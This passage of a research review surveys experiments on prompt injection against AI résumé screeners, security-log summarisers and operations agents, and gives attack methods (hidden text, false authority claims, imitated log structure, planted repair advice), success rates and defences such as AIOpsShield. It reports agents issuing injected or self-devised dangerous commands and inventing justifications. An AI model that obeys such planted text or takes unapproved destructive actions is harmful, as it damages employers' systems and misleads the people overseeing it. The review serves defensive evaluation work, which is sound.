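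Both versions switched to the cashier after a simple hidden command. The standard version justified its choice with invented Python experience, which a recruiter could have checked against the CV. The reasoning version's justification was that the cashier, a native German speaker, would fit in better at a company in Mannheim, and a recruiter would find that harder to dismiss.

A second hidden text contained more instructions, including one to present a poor degree grade as a strength. The standard version of the model left the grade out. The reasoning version followed the instruction, but its letter said the candidate's basic database skills were "reframed as" something more impressive, which revealed the trick.

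Wirth examined how convincing the output is and concludes that reasoning can make a model more dangerous when an injection succeeds. Mu and colleagues instead measured how often attacks work, so their results are compatible with this conclusion. They found that Qwen3 8B followed injected commands less often with reasoning on (23.3%) than off (32.5%). Wirth published only one letter for each combination of model and CV, which is too few to show how often a model would behave this way with or without reasoning.

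In *Injeção Indireta de Prompt no Gemini*, Fidelis and Ladeira tested Gemini 3 Pro in Google Workspace, a product that ordinary offices use. They opened invented résumés in Google Docs and asked Gemini about them in Portuguese, using the default settings. They presented the results at a Brazilian conference in April 2026.

In the first test, Gemini gave a hesitant assessment of a technically weak candidate, then recommended immediate approval after the researchers added a false test result in white text. In the second, it rejected an applicant who lived too far away, then accepted the same applicant after hidden text supplied an address near the office. In the third, it relayed a link whose visible text did not match its destination and gave no warning.

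These were demonstrations without success rates. The first two are useful because they relied largely on false claims, which an assistant might believe even if it ignored every hidden instruction. However, both texts also contained instructions.

### What the experiments leave out

None of these studies used the complete set of applicants for a real vacancy. Baxi and colleagues invented their applicants, Mu and colleagues used software to match real people to jobs, and Akdemir and Levy sampled pairs from Indeed. A popular vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants, many of them clearly unsuitable. A model that reads those applications in batches may behave differently from one that ranks ten near-identical résumés.

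Commercial screening software also tends to have several stages, and a hidden command may be lost in the first. None of these experiments tracked a résumé through all the stages to a recruiter's decision, so the effect of a four-place gain on interviews or job offers is unknown.

The tested models are also becoming dated. The newest ones used as screeners, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025. Augey and colleagues tested two models from the 2026 Qwen3.5 family, but only for detecting injections. Both found all 168 injected résumés in Indeed's collection, although about a quarter of the résumés they flagged had no injection. Spotting an injection when asked to look for one is easier than resisting it while judging a candidate, so these results are weak evidence of how the same models would perform as screeners.

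The largest gap in the research concerns hidden skills lists, which are far more common in real résumés than hidden commands. Mu and colleagues' keyword test comes closest, with success rates between 6.6% and 22.5% in ten of the twelve settings. These rates may understate the effect of hidden skills lists, because the test inserted keywords with web formatting code that makes text invisible and labelled some of them as hidden. Those were signs of manipulation that a skills list extracted from a PDF usually lacks. The false work experience, which succeeded more often than keywords in every setting, had similar signs.

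Researchers could run a fairer test with existing techniques. They could add plausible skills to the text extracted from real résumés, with no sign that the additions had been hidden, and compare the scores with those for the originals and for copies with irrelevant skills added. This would give employers an estimate of how much the most common trick affects scores, which they currently have to guess from experiments on a much rarer one.

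## Experiments on models that summarise and classify logs

Experiments on logs have an advantage over those on résumés because the right answer is known. Recruiters often disagree about a candidate, but a researcher who generates a log entry knows whether it records an attack. Pandey and Bhujang used this knowledge to measure how often injected text makes a model miss an attack.

They generated 200 log entries for each test. Of these, 120 recorded attacks, such as password guessing and attempts to read protected files, and 80 were harmless. They injected text into one attacker-controlled field in each attack entry. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then labelled each entry, summarised it or recommended a response. The model had no tools, so the injected text could do harm only by changing the model's judgement.

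The injected text was of four kinds:

- plain orders to ignore earlier instructions
- false claims of authority, which pose as notes from the company's security staff
- imitation of the log's own structure, which makes a planted conclusion look like part of the system's record
- orders made to look like encoded data.

Pandey and Bhujang tested each kind of text with no defence and with three simple ones. The first defence marks the start and end of every field and tells the model that the contents are untrusted data. The second adds a filter that removes suspicious phrases from the marked fields. The third combines the marking with restricted output, so the model can answer only with one of a few fixed labels or prewritten sentences. Four kinds of text, three tasks and four set-ups make 48 combinations.

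Direct instructions never made a model label an attack harmless, and they succeeded in at most 15% of cases in the other two tasks. Pandey and Bhujang attribute this to safety training, since the phrase they used is well known. But a less familiar instruction worked in LevelBlue's 2025 test, where three models followed an order in a log entry to change a network address.

Falsely claiming authority and imitating the log's structure worked much better. The table gives the percentage of the 120 attacks in which each succeeded.

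| Defence | False authority, label | False authority, summary | False authority, advice | Imitated structure, label | Imitated structure, summary | Imitated structure, advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 49% | 34% | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Marked fields | 15% | 44% | 11% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marked fields and phrase filter | 22% | 35% | 21% | 22% | 27% | 8% |
| Marked fields and restricted output | 33% | 24% | 20% | 16% | 38% | 10% |

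Most of these figures have a margin of error of seven to nine percentage points, so the difference between 15% and 22% may be due to chance, but the difference between 96% and 27% is not.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found in other settings that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds, and much less by the markers around it. This is a likely reason why false authority and imitation succeed.

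The orders made to look encoded failed in all 12 tests that used them. They weren't actually encoded, so this shows little about encoded text. But the model missed none of the attacks in those entries, so its mistakes in the other tests came from the injected text and not from a general inability to recognise attacks. The result also suggests that the attacks were easy to recognise.

### Why summaries did worse than labels

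Without a defence, injections succeeded in 38% of summaries and 21% of labels, averaged over all four kinds of text. Pandey and Bhujang conclude that summarising is the riskiest task, which is true of imitated structure (96% of summaries and 17% of labels). False authority succeeded more often with labels (68%) than with summaries (49%), so a company can't assume that labels are safe.

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. A label counted as a failure only if it marked an attack as harmless, while a summary also failed if it left the attack out or played it down. The nearest equivalent for a label is a downgrade from "malicious" to "suspicious", which happened in fewer than 8% of cases. Counting downgrades would therefore raise the failure rate for labels from 17% to about 25% at most, still far below the 96% for summaries.

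The larger reason is probably that summarising involves more choices than labelling. The model has to choose which evidence to include and how to express doubt, and a planted conclusion determines both. Labelling is a narrower task, and the evidence needed for it is still in the entry. In one example, the model described an entry with an obvious database attack as routine traffic.

None of the summaries in the 96% test included an explicit "benign" label, so an automatic check that searched for such labels would have caught none of the failures. Checking for omissions is harder because it requires knowing what the summary should have contained.

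Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the fields that support any verdict that an entry is harmless. The model could still be misled by a false claim, but an analyst would see that the verdict rested on, say, an attempted username. A company could also ask for a label and a summary in separate prompts and have an analyst review any disagreement. That might catch many of the summaries distorted by text that imitates log structure, though text that claims false authority can affect both answers.

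### Why restricting the output sometimes backfired

Marking the fields cut the share of false-authority attacks labelled harmless from 68% to 15%. Restricting the output as well raised the share to 33%, which meant 40 missed attacks instead of 18. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Pandey and Bhujang point out that restricting the output doesn't stop the model from reading the false claim, whereas the phrase filter can damage the claim first. This explains why the restriction gave no extra protection, but not why it did harm, since both versions marked the fields in the same way.

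They suggest that a forced choice makes a model more likely to label doubtful cases "benign". A model that can answer freely might report both the claim of authorisation and the signs of an attack, and the scoring would not count that as a miss. If it has to choose one word, the claim may determine its choice. However, they describe two options when explaining the forced choice but list three when describing the defence, including "suspicious". If the third option was really available, the model could have used it for doubtful cases, which makes the explanation less convincing.

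The results for the other tasks fit the idea fairly well. Restricting the output also seemed to make advice worse under false authority (20% against 11%), though that difference could be chance. It improved summaries (24% against 44%), perhaps because prewritten sentences leave less room to omit the attack. Restricting the format of an answer mostly helps when the format is the weakness, and does not help a model that has already accepted a false claim.

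### What the averages hide

Pandey and Bhujang report that restricted output, which they call their strongest defence, cut the average success rate of attacks from 26.6% to 11.8%. Half of the tests behind those averages used plain orders or fake encoding, which rarely worked even without a defence. For the two effective kinds of attack alone, the average falls from 50.5% to 23.5%. The defence still removes a little over half of the successes, but the remaining success rate is about twice the published 11.8%.

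The same change affects which defence looks best. Over the two effective kinds, the phrase filter lets through 22.5% and restricted output 23.5%, which is no real difference. Restricted output has the better overall average only because it did better against plain orders, which an informed attacker would be least likely to use.

An attacker who has read the study would also pick the most effective of the four kinds of text. Against the weakest task, the most effective kind succeeds 96% of the time with no defence, 75% with marked fields, 38% with restricted output and 35% with the phrase filter. These figures are more useful than the averages to a company deciding whether to trust its summaries.

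Even the 35% may be optimistic, because the same two researchers wrote both the filter and the text it had to catch. They also give no error rates for the 80 harmless entries in each test. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from flagging harmless entries too, as in Mu and colleagues' résumé study, where the defences also rejected honest applicants. In a log system, this would mean more false alarms for analysts who already have too many.

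### LogInject and its higher success rate

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, tested three production models with LogInject, a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained injected text. With no special defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and up to 88.2%. A combination of defences reduced the success rate to 8.4%.

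The figure to compare with 83.4% is Pandey and Bhujang's 50.5% for the effective kinds of text, which is still about 33 points lower. Their 26.6% is unsuitable for this comparison because it includes the two kinds that barely worked.

The attacks and the scoring probably explain more of the gap than differences between models do. Models could account for a gap of that size, since the same command in the résumé experiments succeeded between 8% and 92% of the time depending on the model and its settings. But the three LogInject models seem to have behaved alike. If 88.2% is the highest rate for any of them, an average of 83.4% means that the lowest was at least 74%. It would be a coincidence if Karanjai and colleagues had picked three unusually weak models.

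The attacks had different aims. Pandey and Bhujang counted only results that hid an attack or discouraged a response, which required the model to disregard evidence in the same entry. Karanjai and colleagues tested concealment, false alarms, information leaks and attempts to take over the output. A false alarm may be easier to produce than concealment, because nothing in a harmless entry proves that no attack took place. Taking over the output may be easier still if following any planted instruction counts as a success.

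The studies also used different defences. Karanjai and colleagues combined input filtering, a more careful prompt and a check on the output. Pandey and Bhujang tested a filter and restricted output only separately, so their results cannot show how much the full combination would have helped. Combining defences may be the main reason for the lower figure of 8.4%.

Karanjai and colleagues describe the fall to 8.4% as a 90.4% reduction, which implies a starting rate of about 87.5%. This is close to the 88.2% maximum and probably not based on the 83.4% average, so they may have measured the defences on the model that was easiest to influence. If so, the other two models might have done slightly better.

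How well filters work also depends on what the attacker has prepared for. Karanjai and colleagues designed one attack to get past simple filters, and it succeeded 76.4% of the time.

Whether 8.4% is low enough depends on what the attacker wants. If attempts were independent, someone who wants a single false alarm would have an even chance of causing one by sending eight requests (0.916^8 ≈ 0.50), while someone who wants to hide an intrusion that left eight log entries would almost certainly fail, because the text would have to work on all of them. Real attempts are not independent, because the same text tends to get the same response from the same model. Still, a defence that seems adequate against concealment may do little to prevent false alarms that waste analysts' time.

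### Ten entries or a hundred

Pandey and Bhujang had the model process each entry separately, but an analyst usually asks about a batch. *The blind sentinel*, from the Emerging Evaluations Project, reports a test of how batch size affects the result. The system searched a collection of logs for entries relevant to the analyst's question and gave only those to the model to summarise. The injected text was meant to make the summary direct readers to a contact address the attacker chose.

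The attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%) across five small open models, but the success rate varied widely between conditions. With ten log entries and one poisoned entry, the attack succeeded in 60.4% of runs, and in 55.6% when the poisoned entry also resembled a relevant security event. These two conditions produced 290 of the 362 successes. With 50 entries and one poisoned entry, the attack never succeeded.

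A success rate of zero can have two causes in such a system. In two of the nine conditions, the search never selected the poisoned entry, so it never reached the model. Leaving out those conditions raises the overall success rate to 20.7%. In the 50-entry test, the poisoned entry reached the model every time but had no effect, possibly because the other entries drew the model's attention away from it.

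Large batches are not a dependable defence, because analysts narrow their searches when they suspect something. A search of one server's logs for one evening may well return only ten entries. The small companies that most need automatic summaries also tend to have fewer log entries.

The attack's success rate also varied by model. Averaged over all nine conditions, it was 26.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 2.4% for Phi-3 Mini. Phi-3 Mini's low rate may not mean that it is secure. Emerging Evaluations Project points out that a model can ignore an injected instruction because it is bad at following instructions in general, which would also make it a poor summariser. All five models are small and old by current standards, so the effect of batch size is more likely to apply to other systems than the specific success rates are.

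### A simulator built from older results

Pandey and Bhujang also tested how well older research predicts what a newer model will do. They wrote a program that imitates an AI analyst, with success rates based on earlier published findings, so that others could run the tests without paying for a model. They compared its results with GPT-4o-mini's in all 48 combinations.

The program predicted that, with no defence, plain orders would get 92% of attacks labelled harmless, but the actual figure was zero. Its prediction for summaries with imitated structure was much closer, at 95% compared with the model's actual rate of 96%, but it underestimated how well that kind of text would still work against defences.

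On average, its predictions were wrong by 30 percentage points for labels, 27 for summaries and 22 for advice. Predicting that no injection would work would have been wrong by about 13, 26 and 13 points. For this model, the older literature was therefore slightly worse than no information for summaries, and much worse for labels and advice.

The errors went in both directions, so readers cannot correct for them by assuming that newer models are safer against all attacks. Developers train models against published attacks, which lowers the success rate of those attacks more than that of others. A company that tests its log assistant only with a famous phrase from 2022 may get a perfect score but learn almost nothing about how well the assistant resists other attacks.

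The same caution applies to Pandey and Bhujang's own results. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and they describe their study as a snapshot of one model. The study is still good evidence that the task and the kind of text make a large difference, but it is poor evidence that a current model would miss 68% of attacks, or any other specific share.

### Cover stories and a current model

A newer test suggests that plain orders are still ineffective and that false explanations still work. For *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) built a simulated company with 35 kinds of log, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its systems. Detection software combined suspicious events into alerts. A model then read each alert and some of the events behind it, and could close the alert before an analyst saw it. Canale tested Gemini 4, one of the strongest models now available,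 and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 flash-lite.

Both models made serious mistakes even without injected text. Of the 39 attacks the detection software had found, Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 and flash-lite closed every alert for 17, so no analyst would have seen those attacks. The models did remove about 90% of the false alarms. They missed a far larger share of attacks than the model in Pandey and Bhujang's study, which recognised every attack unless the injected text interfered. Canale's attacks looked more like normal work, and the simulation included harmless activity that resembled them.

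Fixed instructions in the logs made almost no difference. Flash-lite closed one case because of them, and Gemini 4 closed none. Canale then used a second model as an attacker. It wrote text for fields an intruder could control and tried again if the alert stayed open.

Flash-lite closed 19 of the 46 cases in this test without any injection. The attacker got it to close 22% of the other 27 on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Without the injection-free runs for comparison, the first 19 would also have counted as successful attacks, for a success rate of 74% (34 of 46).

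Gemini 4 closed 4 of its 28 cases without injection. Of the other 24, the attacker got 4 (17%) closed on the first attempt, and no more in up to four attempts. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 37%. The first-attempt figures are more realistic for both models, because an outsider rarely learns whether a company has closed an alert.

The successful texts were plausible excuses for the activity, such as a claim that somebody had authorised it as maintenance. They gave no commands, so they count as data injection. Canale had told the models to treat every field as untrusted data, but that instruction does not help much when the attacker's text is false evidence. A model needs a way to check the excuse, such as a maintenance schedule that outsiders cannot edit. The hidden skills list in a résumé raises the same problem.

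Canale also tested a complete system in which fixed rules sent the most serious alerts directly to analysts. The attacker tried to hide seven attacks in this system and failed each time. Gemini 4 closed two of the alerts, but each attack had set off another alert that the attacker could not influence. Seven cases are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate, but the result suggests that an injection is less damaging when alerts can also reach an analyst without going through the model.

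All of these experiments used artificial companies or small test systems, so they leave open how much injected text survives a real company's log processing and reaches an agent. Seymour's poster *Poisoning the SOC*, presented at DEF CON in 2026, describes work at Salesforce on this question. Real systems shorten and rewrite fields, which could weaken an injection or occasionally strengthen it. A second poster, Wilson's *The Weight of Evidence*, describes tests at Microsoft that altered one piece of evidence at a time. Altering a single field could change an agent's verdict while its reasoning remained coherent. Neither published abstract gives a success rate, so the posters add little to the estimates above.

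Wilson advises companies to look first for alerts that an agent has wrongly closed, because an unnecessary escalation at least gets an analyst's attention. If the agent's explanations sound just as sensible when the verdict is wrong, analysts can't rely on them and would have to check the original evidence for a random sample of closed alerts. If 5% of the closed alerts concealed an attack, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

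## Experiments on agents that carry out fixes suggested in logs

An analyst can reopen an alert that a model wrongly closed, but a command that an agent runs takes effect at once. Companies let agents run commands because people usually read error logs to fix errors. An agent doing that job looks for a cause and a fix, and an outsider who can write to the log can supply both.

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) measured how often agents follow commands that an outsider has placed in logs. Shah wrote 42 records in the style of Amazon's cloud services, including application logs, error reports and the output of automated software builds. An injected command appeared in 32 of them, and the other 10 described ordinary faults. The injected commands would have given an account more access, copied data out, changed settings, created new resources or run an attacker's program.

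Each agent had tools for reading the records and issuing commands. The command tools recorded what the agent tried to run but never ran it. Eight models each processed every record five times under each of three operator instructions. The standard instruction was to investigate problems, with permission to run commands to fix them. The second was to report findings without carrying out any fix, and the third was to carry out fixes directly.

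### Results for eight models

Shah counted an injection as successful if the agent's first dangerous command exactly matched the injected one. The table gives results under the standard instruction, except in the last column.

| Model | Issued the injected command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command on harmless records | Noticed the injection | Issued the injected command when told only to report |
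|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 9% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 9% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 80% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 72% | 0% |

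When told only to report, every model except Llama almost entirely stopped issuing the injected commands. Llama still issued them in 30% of trials. An operator who wants a guarantee that the agent won't run injected commands has to withhold the command tools, because telling the model in the prompt not to use them doesn't prevent it from doing so.

The last column also leaves out a risk, because Shah counted only the commands that agents issued and not the repairs their reports recommended. An agent that obeys the instruction can still present the attacker's fix to an engineer as its own advice.

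Shah reports the effect of the instruction to carry out fixes directly only for the harmless records and for the six injections that would have run an attacker's program. On those six, the instruction increased the number of trials in which GPT-4o issued the injected command from 22 to 28 of 30, but reduced Llama's number from 29 to 19. Shah does not explain the fall. Neither Claude model issued any of the six commands under any instruction.

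### How certain the percentages are

Shah gives a 95% confidence interval for each model's rate of issuing the injected command. Sonnet's interval, 0% to 2.3%, treats its 160 trials as independent, but they are 32 records run five times each, and a model tends to respond to the same record in the same way. For example, GPT-4o never issued the command in five trials of one of the more obvious injections, but issued it in all five trials of a better disguised one.

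If the five repeats always agreed, the study would have only 32 independent results per model, and the upper limit for Sonnet would be about 11% (1 − 0.025^(1/32) ≈ 0.109). The true limit is between 2.3% and 11%. The gap between Llama and Sonnet is large enough to remain clear at either limit, but the order of the models in the middle of the table is less certain than the published intervals indicate.

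Sonnet's 0% has another limitation. Each trial ended as soon as the agent issued a dangerous command. The agent's own dangerous command ended 31 of Sonnet's 160 trials and about two-fifths of Devstral's, and nobody knows whether the agent would have gone on to issue the injected command in those trials.

The result also applies only to Shah's 32 texts. Claude Code, running the same model, followed Tenet's GhostJacking text in nine out of ten tries. Tenet revised at least some of its attacks after each refusal, according to SecurityWeek, whereas Shah wrote every text in advance. The two tests also used different agent software.

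### Dangerous commands without an attacker

Llama issued dangerous commands in 22 of its 50 trials on harmless records. Some of these records were reports of resolved incidents that listed the repairs engineers had made. Shah included them to see whether a model would repeat the repairs. Repeating a command that was right during an earlier failure can cause a new one, even without an attacker.

Opus issued dangerous commands slightly more often on the harmless records (18%) than on the injected ones (15.6%). The injections seem to have changed which dangerous commands Opus issued more than how often it issued them. A company that tested Opus only with injected records would attribute the whole 15.6% to attackers.

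None of these commands appeared when Shah told the agents only to report. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a security framework for agents that manage computer clusters, lists harm from model error alongside harm from attackers. Limits on what an agent can change protect against both, but a filter for injected text doesn't help when a model misreads a log that contains none.

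Other tests suggest that such errors are common. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 repair tasks on widely used open-source applications. The best agent passed 64.3%, and the failures included repairs that made a system unsafe. In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), where faults overlapped as they do in a real company, the best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often found the fault but hardly ever finished a repair while the fault was still active.

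These scores affect how much a company loses by limiting its agent to reporting. If the best agents often fail to complete a repair, an engineer has to check their work anyway, so requiring approval before each change adds less time than it would with a reliable agent.

### Sonnet's other dangerous commands

Although Sonnet never issued an injected command, it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials. Shah says Sonnet devised these itself while investigating or repairing the fault, under the influence of the injected text. Sonnet issued no dangerous commands when given the harmless records, which supports this explanation.

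The result of 0 out of 50 is weaker support than it appears, because there were only ten harmless records. If Sonnet always responded the same way to a given record and took a dangerous step on 19.4% of all records, it would have about a 12% chance of taking none on ten records. The harmless records also described different faults, which may have called for less drastic repairs.

Some of the 31 commands may have been reasonable. Shah classified commands as dangerous if they matched fixed text patterns, which covered changes to access rights, reading of credentials and deletion of resources, among others. An engineer investigating a permissions error might well issue a command that matches one of these patterns. Nobody checked the patterns against human judgement, and Shah calls the method brittle.

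The exact-match measure understates the effect of the injections on several models. Kimi issued the injected command in only 11.9% of trials, but it issued some dangerous command in 42.5%, compared with none on the harmless records. In most of those trials, an attacker who wanted a particular change would not get it, but the company's system could still be broken.

### Noticing an injection and resisting it

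The two Claude models noticed most of the injections and rarely issued the injected command, while Llama noticed none and usually issued it. LogJack nevertheless gives two reasons to doubt that recognising an attack is enough to make a model safe.

Qwen3 Coder Next issued no dangerous command in 59% of trials but remarked on the injection in only 9%. In at least half of its trials, then, it avoided dangerous commands without remarking on the injection. It may have chosen a different fix in those trials, which would not protect it from an attacker whose suggestion seemed better.

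In one trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a record as suspicious and removed the web address that would have received stolen data, but still issued the rest of the injected command. The altered command would have changed a setting on a live system if the test software had run it. The trial did not count towards Gemini's 53.8% because the command no longer matched the original exactly.

The Claude totals do not show whether noticing an injection prevents dangerous commands, though Shah also cites them as evidence that it does not. Sonnet noticed the injection in 115 trials and issued a dangerous command in 31, while Opus noticed it in 128 and issued one in 25. But Sonnet missed the injection in 45 trials and Opus in 32, so all the dangerous commands could have come from trials in which the model missed it. A breakdown by trial would show how often a model noticed the injection and still issued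 a dangerous command.

*INFUSE*, a later benchmark by Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), counts an attack as successful only if the injected text affects what the agent does or decides, not if the agent merely quotes or discusses the text. It records explicit refusals separately. No model refused in more than 1% of attacked runs, so a company that counted refusals would learn almost nothing about how often its agent resisted attacks.

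### Why filters missed the injected text

Shah also ran four commercial or open-source filters on everything the agents read, recording their verdicts without letting them block anything. Microsoft's Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 injected records, Google's Model Armor flagged none, and an open-source classifier from ProtectAI flagged one, along with one harmless record. Amazon's filter does not inspect the results of an agent's tools, so it never examined the records, and Shah's conclusion that log formatting defeats the filters of all three cloud companies is too broad.

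According to Shah, the filters caught the same texts when they appeared without the surrounding log. The log makes a difference because developers train these filters mostly on blatant attacks, while a log's timestamps, service names and error messages make a planted command look like routine operations work. Shah gives no figures for the texts on their own, so readers cannot tell how large the difference was.

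The wording of the texts probably matters as well. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested filters on telemetry, the logs, performance measurements and request records that software produces as it runs. Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed every injection, even though they checked one line at a time instead of a long log. The planted text read like repair advice, and a filter that flagged repair advice would be of little use to an operations team.

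The detector DataSentinel caught 15% of these injections and raised no false alarms, although it had wrongly flagged nearly all the clean résumés in Zhang and colleagues' test. Its behaviour evidently depends heavily on the kind of text, so a company can't rely on a detector's published score if its own documents differ from those used in the test.

### False diagnoses

Pasquini and colleagues studied the use of AI agents to diagnose and repair faults in running software, known as AIOps, or AI for IT operations. They attacked three test applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. The attacker had no account with special access and knew nothing about the agent.

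The attacker sent faulty requests to the application's public pages, and the application logged them as errors, along with some of the text in each request. Enough errors set off an alert, which started the agent, and the agent read the planted text while looking for the cause. The attacker could therefore both plant the text and start the agent that would read it.

The planted text gave a false but plausible cause for the errors and recommended one of three kinds of repair: installing software from a source the attacker controlled, going back to an older version with known security flaws, or weakening a security setting.

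The team tested every combination of the three applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three repairs, five times each. The agent adopted the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials. The attack's success rate ranged from 82% for the hotel service to 97% for the social network. In the hotel service, an outsider could insert text into the telemetry only as part of a web address, and standard URL encoding garbled much of that text.

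The attack on the shop succeeded 92% of the time, even though only about 5.5% of the requests sent to the shop left planted text in its telemetry.

The 90% figure measures how often the agent settled on the attacker's repair, not how often a live system was changed. Another model judged whether each repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand. Pasquini and colleagues designed the attack to work whether an agent or a person carries out the repair. For a company that requires human approval, the 90% is the share of incidents in which an engineer would receive the attacker's advice.

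An engineer might well accept the planted advice when it comes from the agent. In one run, the agent added the server's exact software version to the false diagnosis, which the planted text had not included. This made the advice look like the result of a careful investigation. In the log itself, the same advice appeared where a username should have been, which an engineer would find very strange. Anyone approving an agent's repair should therefore see the log lines behind it as well as the agent's explanation.

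### Why no explicit override is needed

Pasquini and colleagues compared the false diagnoses with ordinary prompt injection. They kept the same kind of malicious repair but replaced the false cause with one of ten well-known openings, most of them requests to ignore instructions or play a role. They used the set-up that had been easiest to attack and turned off GPT-4o's external safeguards. Every attempt failed. The agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of the attempts and ignored it in most of the others.

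Unlike ordinary injection, in which the attacker tells an agent to abandon its task, a false diagnosis appears to help with the task, as Tenet's fake repairs did. The agent can therefore follow the operator faithfully and still do what the attacker wants. Pasquini and colleagues, who released a first version of the study in August 2025, call this adversarial reward-hacking, after the tendency of AI systems to take shortcuts that satisfy a goal only as literally stated.

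The planted text often phrased the repair as an instruction, as a manual would, but it did not address an AI system or claim authority over one. It therefore combined data injection with instruction injection. A model that ignored the instruction but believed the false cause could still work out a harmful repair on its own.

Models that recognised the blatant injections in LogJack often followed those that imitated a company's repair procedures. Devstral's stated justification for one harmful command was that the log documented the solution. Pandey and Bhujang found a similar pattern in models that only give advice, where injections that claimed false authority worked much better than plain orders.

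Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 96% of trials with false diagnoses and 52.5% in LogJack, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. In LogJack, Shah counted only exact copies of a command and included some obvious texts. Pasquini and colleagues, who tested the false diagnoses, tailored each text to the application and accepted any equivalent repair. GPT-4.1, the newer of their two models, adopted the attacker's repair in 84% of trials. They attribute this lower rate to a more capable model being more likely to notice that the planted entries are strange.

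Starting the agent on a schedule, instead of in response to an alert, did not prevent the attack. Pasquini and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and the agent design that had been harder to attack, and 11 of 15 attempts succeeded. Fifteen trials are too few to tell whether the schedule made attacks less likely to succeed.

### Removing outsiders' text from telemetry

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence called AIOpsShield. Before the agent reads the telemetry, AIOpsShield removes all text that outsiders could have written, without trying to recognise attacks.

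The operator first runs the application privately and sends it requests containing a unique marker. AIOpsShield then searches the telemetry for the marker. An attacker can control any field that contains it, so AIOpsShield saves a template for recognising that kind of entry. The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. A language model writes many of the templates, and the researchers recommend that a person check them.

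When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels. A username containing a false diagnosis might become "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused 50 errors. Engineers can still read the original logs.

This works against false claims as well as commands, because the agent sees neither. It would also remove the cover stories that misled models in Canale's tests, if those stories came from fields the templates covered.

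AIOpsShield blocked every attack when the team reran the experiments. However, it finds attacker-controlled fields with the same program the attack uses to plant its text, so it was likely to cover the fields the attack could reach. A harder test would have another team look for fields the program missed. Pasquini and colleagues argue that the defender has the advantage because a company can read its own source code. That advantage lasts only if the company updates the templates whenever its developers add a new error message.

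To test whether AIOpsShield impairs performance when no attack is under way, the researchers gave an agent 12 repair and diagnosis tasks, three times each with AIOpsShield and three times each without it. The agent completed 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. The researchers conclude that the effect on performance is insignificant, but the test was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The agent failed five of the tasks every time in both conditions, so those 15 runs per condition could not show a drop in performance.

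The choice of faults also favoured the defence. The tasks involved a wrong network port and a missing database user, both of which an agent can diagnose without reading anything a customer typed. Some real faults occur only when a customer enters a particular character or an unusually long name. An agent that couldn't read the customer's text would see that requests were failing but not what the failed requests had in common.

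Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on AI systems that security teams use to investigate break-ins. Their defence, AIOpsShield, would suit these systems less well than agents that repair software, because investigations need the attacker's text as evidence.

### Tests on newer models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated LogJack or the AIOps attack on models released since mid-2026. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026) cites the AIOps attack and defence but does not retest either. Podala Narasimha's October framework proposes a way to measure such attacks but reports no success rates.

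INFUSE is the closest recent test, though it places injected text in files, settings and program output instead of cloud logs. Across 19 models and 26,220 attacked runs without a defence, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. Newer models were not reliably safer. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 12.6% of the time, about half of GPT-5's 26.3%, but the rate for the older and smaller GPT-5 Nano was only 8.4%. GPT-5 often treated the injected instruction as a necessary step and also completed the user's task, so the user had little reason to suspect an attack.

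Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but this does not confirm its result in LogJack. Nguyen and colleagues warn that many of its runs hit a spending limit and ended early. A separate automatic check for traces of the attack, such as altered files, put Sonnet's rate at 11.4%.

The software around the model also matters. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had succeeded against a simple research agent and repeated them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, with the same models. Of these, 102 (22%) succeeded again. Part of this drop would probably have occurred even with the same software, because the team chose attacks that had already worked once, and some of those had worked by luck. But Shah also used a simple research agent, so the result is a reason to expect lower success rates than LogJack's in products with more restricted tools.

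The newest models may well do better. Willison (2026) judged in June that training by the leading laboratories had made injection much harder, but still advised against using a model where an injection could do irreversible damage. Willison also argued that even 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee that a more skilled attacker would fail.

Shah published LogJack's records and test software, so a new test would take little work. It would also be safe, because the commands never run. The test would be more informative if the agent could continue after its first dangerous command, and if someone also checked whether the agents that were told only to report had recommended the attacker's fix.

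## Why models confuse data with instructions, and how far training helps

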